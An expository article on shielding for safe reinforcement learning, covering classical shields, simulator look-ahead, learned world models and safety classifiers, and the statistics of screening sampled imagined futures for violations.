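# Safety labels in learned world models: screening imagined futures for violations

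## Shields, world models and the role of a handcrafted abstraction

An agent can check its actions for danger before taking them if it has a model that predicts their results and a rule that separates safe results from unsafe ones. In the oldest version of this method, engineers write both the model and the rule by hand. Since 2021, researchers have also built agents that learn both from recorded experience. Learning them makes the method usable in environments too complicated to describe in advance, but the resulting check can be wrong.

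The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and outputs an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it to increase the expected sum of rewards.

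An observation often reveals only part of the state. The state of an Atari 2600 game is the content of 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers, while the agent receives a picture of 210 by 160 pixels. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that one picture can correspond to many memory states. The standard description of such a setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, and a rule for what the agent observes in each state. The agent usually needs some memory of earlier observations to act well.

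Training for reward does not by itself produce safe behaviour, because a policy can earn a high average reward and still cause an occasional disaster. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 safety properties for Atari games, such as not losing a life or not letting a gun overheat, and tested seven trained agents on each property from 30 starting positions. Only 72 of the 301 agent-property pairs had no violations in all 30 runs, and for 24 of the 43 properties, every agent had at least one violation. Safety and reward were correlated (0.69), but not closely enough to rely on high reward as a sign of safety.

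### Classical shielding

A shield is a separate component that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. Control theorists call this a safety filter. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces the first shields to work by Bloem and others in 2015, which did not involve learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement-learning agents, and later authors call this version classical shielding.

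It takes two inputs. The first is a safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next" for describing sequences of events. The requirement must be one whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. The second is an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that keeps what matters for safety and may leave out everything else.

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank. Water leaves the tank at 0 to 1 litre a second and enters at 1 to 2 litres a second while a valve is open. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, but nobody knows in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The abstraction needs to include only the flow rates and the valve, not this relationship.

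From the requirement and the abstraction an algorithm builds a game with two players. The environment player picks what happens next, within the limits of the abstraction, and the system player picks the action. The algorithm then computes the winning region $W$, the set of game states from which the system player can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment player does. In game state $g$, with $l$ standing for the relevant part of the current observation, the shield allows the actions

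$$\lambda(g, l) = \{a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next game state. For the tank the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. No engineer wrote that number down. It follows from the rules: at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100.

The winning region matters because a violation often becomes unavoidable before it occurs. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. Once the car can no longer stop in time, it is in a doomed state, even though it is still on the road. A shield that checked only for the fall would let the car enter that state.

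Engineers can place the shield before the agent, so that the policy chooses from a list of safe actions, or after it, so that the shield overrides an unsafe choice. The second arrangement works even with a policy that no longer learns. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that both arrangements have two properties. The first is correctness. From every state in $W$, whatever the next observation, at least one action leads back into $W$, so the shield always has an action to permit and the run never reaches a violation. The second is minimal interference. The shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action would carry a non-zero probability of a later violation no matter what the agent did next.

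Both properties hold only if the real environment conforms to the abstraction. If the environment ever does something the abstraction excludes, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state. The system player counts as having won from then on, so the shield need not forbid any action. A leak that drained the tank at 3 litres a second, for example, would void the guarantee.

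A shield therefore depends heavily on the quality of its abstraction, which a person has to write. Computing the shield was quick in these experiments, taking at most two seconds for the tank, two grid worlds and a simulated car. But the car's shield relied on the car's exact position and heading to determine which sides were within 60 pixels of a wall. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the agent received only screen images, while the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers from the simulator's state. Without that access, somebody would have to write a program that recovers those quantities from pixels.

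Handcrafting an abstraction is impractical for many environments. Giacobbe and Kroening report that the mechanics of Atari games are hidden inside the emulator, the program that imitates the old console, and that even simple properties were difficult to define from the console's memory. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, add that handcrafted models of complex environments suffer from inaccuracies and human biases. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge the burden but argue that it is unavoidable, because if the set of safe actions depends on the state, there has to be some approximate model of which actions are unsafe when. That argument seems right, but it leaves open who or what supplies the model.

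### Looking ahead in the simulator

Giacobbe and Kroening's method, bounded prescience shielding, needs no abstraction because it uses the game's own emulator to run forward from the current state, try some actions, and roll back. Someone still has to write a labelling function that marks each state as safe or unsafe. This was easy for some properties, since the emulator provides the score and the number of lives left. Others required code that examined particular pixels or tracked objects on the screen, which Giacobbe and Kroening describe as by far the most laborious and error-prone kind of labelling.

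Before each move, the shield looks for a sequence of $H$ steps (the horizon) that starts with the agent's preferred action and in which every state is safe. If no such sequence exists, the shield tries the agent's second choice, then its third, and so on. If every action fails, it allows the original choice.

With $n$ actions available at each step, the shield may have to examine up to $n^H$ sequences. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, so a horizon of 3 means at most 5,832 sequences and a horizon of 5 means almost 1.9 million. The shield usually examines far fewer, because it first follows the agent's own policy and explores alternatives only when that path leads to a violation. The maximum still grows exponentially with the horizon, and Goodall and Belardinelli describe the overhead as substantial even at a horizon of 5.

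Giacobbe and Kroening tested the shield with a horizon of 5 on two widely used types of agent, DQN and IQN. With the shield, both satisfied all the "shallow" properties, those whose violations an agent can always avoid by acting differently within the last ten frames. One such property is not overheating the gun in *Assault*, since the agent can stop firing. But with or without the shield, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run for the DQN agent, and 21 did for the IQN agent. A horizon of 5 cannot help in *Bowling*, where a ball that misses all the pins left the player's hand hundreds of frames earlier.

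He et al. identify two drawbacks of replacing the abstraction with a simulator. First, the simulator has to be available while the agent acts, which may be difficult if it takes a lot of computation to run (and a physical robot cannot rewind the world as it could an emulator). Second, because the horizon is finite, an agent can start from a safe state, pass every check, and still reach a state where a violation is inevitable but more than $H$ steps away. The winning region had excluded such states. Classical shielding behaves like the same procedure with an infinite horizon.

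### The recurrent state-space model

A third source of the predictions is a world model, which learns from experience to predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds an early form in work by Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module trained to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber made the idea influential in deep learning with *World Models* (2018). Their system compressed each image into a short vector and predicted how the vectors would change over time. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a video game using only the model's predictions of the game, and aimed to transfer the policy to the game itself.

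Most of the methods for screening imagined futures build on one particular design, the recurrent state-space model. It comes from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, and it is the core of the Dreamer agents that followed. It represents the situation at time $t$ by a latent state, a compressed internal vector made of two parts, $h_t$ and $z_t$. In the notation of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, with $o_t$ for the observation, the central equations are

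$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$
$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$
$$\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

The first line computes the deterministic part, $h_t$, which is always the same for the same inputs. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, computes $h_t$ from the previous latent state and the previous action. This part is the model's memory, which it needs when it can observe only part of the environment. For example, in one of the 2018 test tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, the camera is fixed and the cart can move out of view.

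The second and third lines give the distributions from which the model samples the stochastic part. The posterior $q$ uses the current observation, while the prior $p$ uses only $h_t$ and so amounts to a prediction of the posterior before the observation arrives.

The experiments in the 2018 paper indicated that planning works well only when the model has both deterministic and random parts. A purely deterministic model predicts a single future even where several are possible, and a planner that searches for high-reward actions tends to find and exploit the model's inaccuracies. A model with purely random transitions has trouble carrying information across many steps.

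Training uses recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards. Further networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ together to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Training reduces the errors in these outputs, which pushes the latent state to hold useful information. The training objective also includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they agree. The 2025 version includes this divergence twice, once with weight 1 to move the prior towards the posterior, so that the predictions improve, and once with weight 0.1 to move the posterior towards the prior, so that the latent states become easier to predict.

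The latent state could become perfectly predictable by holding no information about the image. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues switch both terms off once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), leaving the reconstruction and prediction errors to shape the latent state.

Once the prior has learned to approximate the posterior, the model can run without observations. The agent encodes what it has observed so far into a current latent state $(h_t, z_t)$. It picks a candidate action $a_t$, computes $h_{t+1}$ from the first equation, and draws $\hat z_{t+1}$ from the prior, because no observation for time $t+1$ exists yet. The next step starts from $(h_{t+1}, \hat z_{t+1})$. Repeating this $H$ times produces an imagined future, a sequence of latent states for actions the agent has not carried out. Because each $\hat z$ is drawn at random, a second run from the same state with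 the same actions can end differently.

The Dreamer papers call this process imagination. It takes little computation because the model never has to produce an image along the way, and *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes imagining thousands of futures in parallel. In the 2025 paper's examples of a maze and a four-legged robot, the model predicted the next 45 frames from five images and the full list of actions. These examples illustrate what the model can do, but a predicted image can look right and still miss a small detail that determines whether a state is safe. *DreamTest* (2026) adapts the design to generate test episodes in which a trained agent might fail.

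Dreamer uses imagination only for training. It improves its policy on imagined futures, which are 16 steps long in the 2025 version, but when it acts in the environment, it takes actions straight from the policy without looking ahead. A shield would have to look ahead before each action. The world model already has what this requires because, like a handwritten abstraction, it has states and predicts how actions lead from one to the next. But its training objective doesn't mark any latent state as a collision or a fall, so the model doesn't identify violations.

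In 2021, He and colleagues introduced latent shielding, in which the agent learns the abstraction from its own experience, as a world model, instead of relying on a handcrafted one. The agent also learns which of the abstraction's states are unsafe, using recorded time steps in which violations are labeled.

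## What a safety label is and how a classifier learns it from latent states

In latent shielding, the labels on the recorded time steps come from a labelling function,

$$L : S \to \{\text{safe}, \text{unsafe}\},$$

which takes the true state of the environment at one time step and returns whether a violation of the safety requirement has occurred. He and colleagues compare it to a second reward signal with only two values. They assume that the environment provides this signal, and note that classical shielding assumes more. A handwritten abstraction has to predict what each action will lead to, while a labelling function only has to recognise a violation once it has happened.

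The agent can't apply $L$ to an imagined future, because $L$ needs the true state and an imagined future has only latent states. It therefore needs a safety classifier, a learned function $\ell$ that predicts the label from the latent state. Let $x_t = (h_t, z_t)$ be the latent state at time $t$. The classifier is trained so that $\ell(x_t)$ agrees with $L(s_t)$ on as many time steps as possible.

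### Violations, costs and margins

The simplest safety label marks only whether a violation is happening at the current step, so a state is labeled "safe" even if a later violation is already unavoidable. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated robot arm that has to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. In one recorded failure, the red blocks start to tip at step 14 and lie flat at step 28. The robot could no longer save the blocks at step 14, but the classifier marks only the final observation as a failure. This is correct, because it was trained to detect only current violations. Finding the states where a later violation is unavoidable takes a further calculation that uses the labels as input.

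A cost turns the label into a number. In approximate model-based shielding, the 2023 successor to latent shielding, Goodall and Belardinelli set

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_t \text{ satisfies the safety formula} \\ C & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $C = 10$ in their experiments. Costs can be added up over an imagined future, which words cannot. But this cost contains no more information than the label did: a near miss costs 0, and every violation costs 10, however serious it is.

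A margin is a function $\ell$ whose sign gives the label. The states with $\ell(s) < 0$ form the failure set, and the size of $\ell(s)$ can show how far away failure is. Control engineers usually write the margin by hand as a distance. For a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 metres, Nakamura and colleagues' reference margin is $d^2 - 0.5^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the obstacle's centre. The margin is 0.11 (safe) at 0.6 metres and −0.09 (unsafe) at 0.4 metres.

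Many failures have no such formula. In Nakamura and colleagues' main experiment, a real robot arm must pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A handwritten margin would have to describe how the gripper, the soft bag, the sweets and the table interact, and the cameras can't show where the sweets are inside the bag. A person looking at a picture can still tell whether sweets have fallen out, so Nakamura and colleagues learn a margin from labels with only two values. The sign of the learned margin has a clear meaning, but its size is much less meaningful.

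### Where the labels come from

He et al. write the safety requirement as a formula in temporal logic and use a program to monitor it. In their grid world, where an agent moves between squares to reach targets, the formula requires the agent to stay out of red squares until the episode ends. After every step, the program rewrites the formula into whatever remains to be satisfied, a technique called progression. As long as the agent avoids red squares, the requirement stays the same. If the agent enters one, the formula can no longer be satisfied, and the program records a violation. The agent stores the result for each step as a 0 or 1, alongside that step's observation, action and reward.

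Goodall and Belardinelli use five Atari games. At each step, their agent receives a set of facts about the state, such as "hit" or "out of oxygen", and a formula over these facts determines whether the state is safe. In *Seaquest*, the submarine game, the formula requires that the submarine is not hit, does not run out of oxygen, and surfaces only with a diver on board. These formulas contain no temporal operators, so the result depends only on the current state. The facts come from the labelling functions that Giacobbe and Kroening's team wrote for the Atari emulator.

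In a simulator, the label can come from exact quantities that the agent never receives. In the block task, a red block counts as fallen when it is tilted to within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of the table. The robot receives only two camera views and the positions of its joints and gripper. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) also takes its failure labels from each environment's simulator. Labeling every recorded step this way takes almost no effort, but it works only for failures that somebody can define in the simulator's variables.

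People had to label the data for the bag of Skittles by hand. There were 1,300 recorded attempts, called trajectories: 1,000 with random actions, 150 demonstrations in which a person picked up the bag without spilling, and 150 demonstrations with a spill. An annotator looked for the first frame in each trajectory that showed a failure. Every earlier frame counted as safe and every later one as unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues report that this took the lead author about 2.5 hours, or roughly seven seconds per trajectory.

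The annotator can mark only the start of the failure because the sweets stay spilled. For a failure that can end, such as a car crossing into the wrong lane and returning, the annotator would have to mark the end as well. The annotator can also label only what the cameras show, so frames would be marked safe if a spilled sweet had rolled out of view. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that models trained on images and text could take over the annotation, but they did not try this.

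### From labels to a loss function

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. He and colleagues add one term to the loss of the world model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{observation}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{violation}}.$$

The first three terms are the world model's usual ones, and the new term is a weighted binary cross-entropy. If $y_t$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $p_t$ is the probability of a violation that the classifier outputs, its standard form for one time step is

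$$-\left[\, w\, y_t \log p_t + (1 - y_t)\log(1 - p_t) \,\right].$$

He and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 3. If the classifier gives an actual violation a violation probability of 0.1, the loss is $3 \times 2.3 = 6.9$. The opposite mistake, giving a safe step a violation probability of 0.9, has a loss of 2.3.

The weight makes the classifier more cautious when the latent state does not determine whether a time step is a violation. If a share $q$ of the time steps with the same latent state are violations, the loss is smallest when the classifier outputs $3q/(1+2q)$, which passes one half at $q = 1/4$. A classifier that returns the more likely class will therefore mark the state unsafe once a quarter of these time steps are violations, instead of half. The classifier misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms.

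Goodall and Belardinelli instead add a cost head, a small network that predicts $c_t$ from the latent state. It has the same design as the Dreamer agent's reward predictor. The network assigns probabilities to a set of fixed values on a compressed scale, and the prediction is computed from their weighted average. The prediction can therefore be any number between 0 and 10, or fall outside that range.

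Predicting a numeric cost reportedly lets the agent spread its uncertainty about when a violation will happen over consecutive states. If a crash has a cost of 10 and the model can't tell whether it will happen at step 6 or step 7, the cost head can output 5 for each step, so the total is still 10. A classifier that must label each step safe or unsafe might mark both safe, and the crash would not be counted.

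The advantage holds over a classifier that outputs only yes or no. It is less clear when the classifier outputs a probability, because a probability of 0.5 at each of two steps carries the same information as a cost of 5 at each. Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments compare whole agents and don't test the two kinds of head against each other. Their agent also contains a binary classifier for violations, which it uses to treat the first violation as the end of the imagined future, so later costs don't count.

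Nakamura and colleagues train a margin with a hinge loss, which is zero for any output far enough on the correct side. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the world model's encoder, which turns an observation into a latent state, and let $o^+$ and $o^-$ be observations with the labels safe and unsafe. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}} \sum_{o^+} \max\bigl(0,\ \delta - \ell(\mathcal{E}(o^+))\bigr) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{unsafe}}} \sum_{o^-} \max\bigl(0,\ \delta + \ell(\mathcal{E}(o^-))\bigr),$$

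where $N_{\text{safe}}$ and $N_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the numbers of observations of each kind and $\delta$ is a positive constant.

If $\delta = 1$ and the classifier outputs 0.3 for a safe frame, with all the sweets still in the bag, the sign is right but the loss is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. Training therefore raises the output until it reaches 1, where the loss is zero. If the classifier also outputs 0.3 for an unsafe frame, with sweets on the table, the sign is wrong and the loss is $1 + 0.3 = 1.3$. Training then lowers the output until it reaches −1, where the loss is again zero.

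The constant $\delta$ is positive so that a useless classifier, one that outputs 0 for every latent state, doesn't get zero loss. With $\delta = 1$, that classifier has an average loss of 1 on the safe frames and another 1 on the unsafe ones.

Beyond $\delta$ the loss is zero and no longer constrains the output, so two frames equally far from a spill may get 2 and 9. Later calculations use the size of the margin as well as its sign, so Nakamura and colleagues pass the output through tanh, which compresses it into the range from −1 to 1. The two frames then get 0.96 and 1.00. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* addresses a related problem, an output that changes too abruptly at the boundary. Its loss includes a penalty that pulls the classifier's slope towards a chosen value at points between the latent features of failures and non-failures.

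### Training with the world model or after it

The effect of the classifier's loss depends on which parameters it can change. In joint training, the classifier's error passes back through the latent state into the encoder and the rest of the world model. If two situations have different labels but nearly the same latent state, training can change the encoder to separate them. When engineers train the classifier afterwards, they freeze the world model and adjust only the classifier, which can use only the information already in the latent state.

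He and colleagues train the classifier jointly with the world model. Nakamura and colleagues do the same for the simulated car and the blocks, then freeze the result. For the real robot, they first train a world model called DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, extracts from camera images. They then train a small classifier on those features. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) combines the hinge loss with joint training through the entire world model, which in theory makes the latent state keep the information the label depends on.

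A filter can also learn a separate representation for the safety labels without changing the world model. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes filters that do this with an additional encoder trained only on those labels.

Nakamura and colleagues point out that training the classifier after the world model lets engineers label a smaller part of the data, since the world model can learn from unlabelled recordings. For a new safety requirement, engineers also need to train only a new classifier, although the filter Nakamura and colleagues use must then recompute the safety values that depend on it. With joint training, engineers need the labels before the world model is finished, and they may have to retrain it if a requirement changes.

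Whichever order engineers choose, the classifier is usually trained on latent states that the encoder computed from real observations. When a shield checks an imagined future, however, the classifier receives latent states that the world model predicted without any observation. These resemble the encoded states only to the extent that the model predicts well, so high accuracy on recorded frames does not establish that the classifier labels predicted states correctly.

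### Violations in the training data

A classifier can't learn the boundary between safe and unsafe states from safe examples alone. He and colleagues call visiting unsafe states during training a necessary sacrifice, unless the agent can train on other data first. Their agent begins with episodes of random actions, 5 in the grid world and 50 in a driving task, and learns partly from its own safety violations.

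Nakamura and colleagues list as a limitation that their filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the model's training data must also include some unsafe behaviour. If no recording shows a bag emptying, the model has no basis for predicting this, and even a perfect classifier would never receive the latent state it should reject.

A comparison by He and colleagues fits this explanation, but the evidence is thin. They gave three agents the same starting image and the same ten actions in the grid world, then turned each agent's predictions back into images. Their own agent's images were the most accurate. An agent protected by bounded prescience shielding, which looks ahead in the real simulator, did worse. He and colleagues suggest that the shielded agent represented unsafe states poorly because it had never entered one, but also that the violation loss may have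 helped their own agent. One sequence judged by eye isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Collecting examples of violations is easy when a failure means sweets spilled on a table or a lost life in a game. It is a serious obstacle for a car or a surgical robot, because the recordings would have to come from simulation, staged failures or past accidents.

Violations are usually rare even in data that contains them. In He and colleagues' fixed grid world, the trained agent without a shield averaged 2.25 violations per 500-step test episode, or fewer than one per 200 steps. If 1% of the recorded steps are violations, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 99% of the time but useless as a shield. With ordinary cross-entropy, the safe steps dominate the loss and bias the classifier towards "safe" wherever the latent state is ambiguous.

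The methods correct for this to different degrees. With a weight of 3, the violations in this example still make up only about 3% of the total weight. The hinge loss averages over safe and unsafe observations separately, so each group counts for half, and one unsafe frame weighs as much as 99 safe ones. This also biases the classifier much more strongly towards false alarms. An ideal classifier trained with that loss would mark an ambiguous latent state unsafe if its chance of being a violation exceeded 1%, the share of violations in the data.

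Neither correction adds new information. A hundred frames from the same spill still show only one way of spilling. For the block task, Nakamura and colleagues drew 10% of each training batch from 200 demonstrations by a human operator, some safe and some unsafe, and the rest from the robot's own attempts. Every batch therefore included human examples, whatever the robot did.

When the agent learns while its shield is active, the classifier also affects the data it later learns from. He and colleagues give the example of a classifier that initially marks every state unsafe. The shield then blocks exploration, so the agent collects no experience that could correct the classifier. They therefore start training with the shield off and turn it on once the violation loss has stopped falling quickly. In the first 100 episodes in the fixed grid world, agents trained with such a schedule consistently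 earned more reward than agents without one. However, during the unshielded period the agent commits violations that a working shield might have prevented.

### Specifying the constraint with an image

All these classifiers fix the meaning of "unsafe" during training, but a robot that sweeps objects across a table may have to keep them out of one area today and collect them there tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the constraint while the robot is in use by supplying a picture of the outcome to avoid.

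The world model encodes the picture as a latent state $x_c$. A small network called a failure projector, $P$, then maps both $x_c$ and the current latent state $x$ to shorter vectors, and the margin is

$$\ell(x; x_c) = -\operatorname{sim}\bigl(P(x), P(x_c)\bigr).$$

Here $\operatorname{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The margin falls as the present situation more closely resembles the forbidden picture. A state counts as a failure when its margin is at or below a threshold $\tau$, which replaces zero as the boundary.

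The projector has to learn which resemblances matter. For a simulated car, Agrawal and colleagues trained it on pairs of images. The target similarity for each pair was $1 - d^2/\sqrt{2}$, with a minimum of −1, where $d$ is the distance in metres between the car's positions in the two images. The target is 1 for two images of the same position and about 0.82 for positions half a metre apart. It does not depend on the car's heading.

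They set $\tau$ by conformal calibration, using held-out pairs of images that a user would regard as showing the same failure. For the car, these were pairs with positions less than 0.5 metres apart. With 999 such pairs and a permitted error rate of 10%, for example, $\tau$ would be the 900th smallest margin, and a new pair drawn in the same way would fall inside the failure set with a probability of at least 90%. For the car, they allowed an error rate of only 0.5%. This guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the complete filter, which also has to predict whether the car can still avoid the failure.

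To train that complete filter, Agrawal and colleagues picked images at random from the world model's data and treated each as a possible constraint. They compared its classifications for 50 constraint images with an exact calculation that included the doomed states. The filter marked 8.2% of the unsafe states as safe. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle missed 4.1%, though its test covered only that obstacle. When used to steer the car away from danger, the two filters kept it safe in 92.4% and 90.8% of runs, a difference of about four runs in 250. In this test, the flexibility therefore led to more missed hazards but made little difference to how often the car stayed safe.

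The filter needed both the projector and the latent states. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the world model's latent states directly, without the projector, the filter missed 48% of the unsafe states. A filter that received only projected vectors kept the car safe in just 50.4% of runs, because the projection had discarded the heading, which the filter needs to determine where the car is going.

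Recalibration also changed the size of the forbidden area without retraining. With thresholds set for radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. But in each setting, between 7% and 12% of the runs still ended in the failure set.

In the hardware experiment, a robot arm swept small objects with a brush while a camera watched the table. Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recorded sweeps that headed for the forbidden arrangement, each with its own constraint picture. With AnySafe, the objects spent less than 2% of the time closer to that arrangement than the threshold allowed. Three fixed filters, each trained for one region of the table, often failed when the picture did not match their regions. That result follows almost directly from the design. A more informative test used pictures of the three regions themselves,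 and AnySafe produced safety values similar to those of the specialised filters. It also detected a constraint halfway between two regions, which all three fixed filters missed.

Agrawal and colleagues state that the method adapts only to images from the world model's training data, and that the projector needs detailed labels. For the sweeping task, these labels were the objects' pixel coordinates in 300 trajectories, which are more detailed than a safe or unsafe mark on each frame. The labels also determine which constraints the user can specify with a picture. If the projector is trained on positions, the user can choose where objects must not go, but a picture of a broken cup would convey only the cup's location.

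## Checking imagined futures over a fixed horizon

In latent shielding, the policy proposes an action, the world model predicts what might follow, and the safety classifier checks the predicted states for violations before the agent takes each action. He et al. built the first version on a Dreamer agent. They called the algorithm approximate bounded prescience shielding because it approximates the shield that Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues ran inside the game emulator.

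### H-bounded safety

Both shields aim to enforce the same property, H-bounded safety. Take a state $s$ and the set $\varrho_H(s)$ of all trajectories that start there and contain $H$ states, or fewer if the episode ends first. A trajectory is safe if the labelling function returns "safe" for every state in it. A policy $\pi$ is H-bounded safe if one of two conditions holds in every state $s$:

- some safe trajectory in $\varrho_H(s)$ begins with the action $\pi(s)$, or
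- $\varrho_H(s)$ contains no safe trajectory at all.

The second condition exempts the policy when no action would avoid a violation. He et al. call a violation inevitable if every trajectory from the current state is unsafe.

The definition ignores anything that happens after the $H$ states, and it is lenient about chance. Suppose a car is close to a cliff and its brakes respond only half the time. There is a trajectory in which the brakes respond and the car stops, so the definition permits braking this late, even though the car falls in half of all cases. Goodall and Belardinelli later restated bounded safety as a probability. For a fixed policy $\pi$, a state $s_0$ satisfies $\Delta$-bounded safety if

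$$P(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n \text{ are all safe} \mid \pi) \geq 1 - \Delta.$$

He and colleagues' algorithm already estimates a probability of this kind, although they state their goal in the older form.

### The algorithm

Before each action, the agent goes through these steps:

1. The policy proposes an action $a$ in the current latent state $x_t$.
2. The world model predicts $N$ futures of $H$ steps each. They all begin with $a$. The later actions come from the policy with random noise added, $a_i = \pi(\hat x_i) + \eta$, where $\eta$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$.
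3. The classifier labels every predicted state. A future counts as unsafe if at least one of its $H$ states is unsafe.
4. If the share of unsafe futures is no greater than a threshold $\epsilon$, the agent carries out $a$.
5. If the share is greater than $\epsilon$, the shield searches the other actions for one with a safe trajectory. If it finds none, the agent takes a random action.

Testing one action takes $N \times H$ predictions, a number that grows in proportion to the horizon. In an exhaustive search, the number of predictions grows exponentially. He and colleagues report that in the car-driving task described below, the bounded prescience shield examined 1,024 trajectories at every step, one for each sequence of five actions with four choices per action, while the latent shield sampled 10 or 20. Sampling saved little computation in their grid world, where five actions and a horizon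 of 2 give only 25 sequences.

He and colleagues don't fully specify the search in step 5. They write that the shield considers the other actions "until a safe trajectory is found", which could mean that a replacement must pass the same test as the original action, or that one safe imagined future is enough. The second test is much easier to pass. An action with a 90% risk of a violation would produce at least one safe future in 20 about 88% of the time. They also don't explain how the shield goes through "all the other actions" when the action is a continuous quantity such as acceleration.

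If every action fails the check, bounded prescience shielding uses the policy's original choice, while latent shielding picks an action at random. The difference matters little if a violation is inevitable within the horizon. But if the classifier has wrongly predicted a violation, picking at random discards a choice that may have been good.

### How much 20 samples can detect

He and colleagues list $N = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.15$ for the grid world. With these values, three unsafe futures make a share of exactly 0.15, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the action passes. Four make a share of 0.20 and trigger the shield.

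Now suppose that the world model and the classifier are both correct, and that the action has a true violation risk of 0.3 over the horizon. On average 6 of the 20 futures will be unsafe, but the number varies from one sample to the next. The probability of drawing three or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.3^k \, 0.7^{20-k} \approx 0.107.$$

The shield therefore lets an action with twice the permitted risk pass about 11% of the time. The same calculation for other risks, and for the 10 futures listed for the driving task, gives these probabilities of passing:

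| True risk | 20 futures | 10 futures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 91% |
| 0.15 | 65% | 54% |
| 0.30 | 11% | 15% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

With fewer futures, the shield misses more hazards and also raises more false alarms.

The shield draws new futures at every step, so a risky action gets repeated chances to pass. An action with a risk of 0.3 would have a 68% chance of passing at least once if the agent proposed it ten times in the same situation.

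Sampling more futures makes a high risk less likely to pass the check by chance. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, draw 512 futures for each check. With that many, a risk of 0.3 would almost never pass the same threshold of 0.15. But more samples only bring the estimate closer to the risk in the world model, which may differ from the risk in the environment.

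The example depends on details that He and colleagues give inconsistently. Their algorithm overrides an action if the share of unsafe futures exceeds $\epsilon$, but their formula for the shielded policy accepts an action only if the probability is below $\epsilon$. Under the formula, three unsafe futures in 20 would trigger the shield, and the action with a risk of 0.3 would pass about 4% of the time. They also write that the threshold in the grid world fell steadily from 0.5 to 0.125 during training, but they list it as 0.15 in their table of settings. At 0.5, the algorithm overrides an action only if at least 11 of the 20 futures are unsafe, so early in training it would have blocked only the actions that looked most dangerous.

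### The policy inside the imagined futures

After the first action, the imagined futures follow the agent's own policy, as though no shield would intervene again. He and colleagues chose this to save computation by not checking actions that the agent is unlikely to take. The noise adds some less likely futures to the sample. The resulting test still differs from H-bounded safety, which requires only that some safe continuation exists.

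Suppose a car's policy always accelerates, and a cliff is a few steps ahead. Accelerating for one more step is harmless if the car brakes afterwards, but in the imagined futures the policy keeps accelerating and the car falls, so the shield rejects the action. The shield may reject braking too, because the policy accelerates again after braking for one step. If the shield also tests replacement actions by imagining that the policy takes over afterwards, it could reject all of them and leave the agent to act at random, even though steady braking would have been safe.

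*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead assumes that a backup policy, trained to make violations as unlikely as possible, takes over after the proposed action. In the example, the car would accelerate once and then brake, so the action would pass. This permits more actions, but it requires a backup policy that can bring the agent to safety when the shield activates it.

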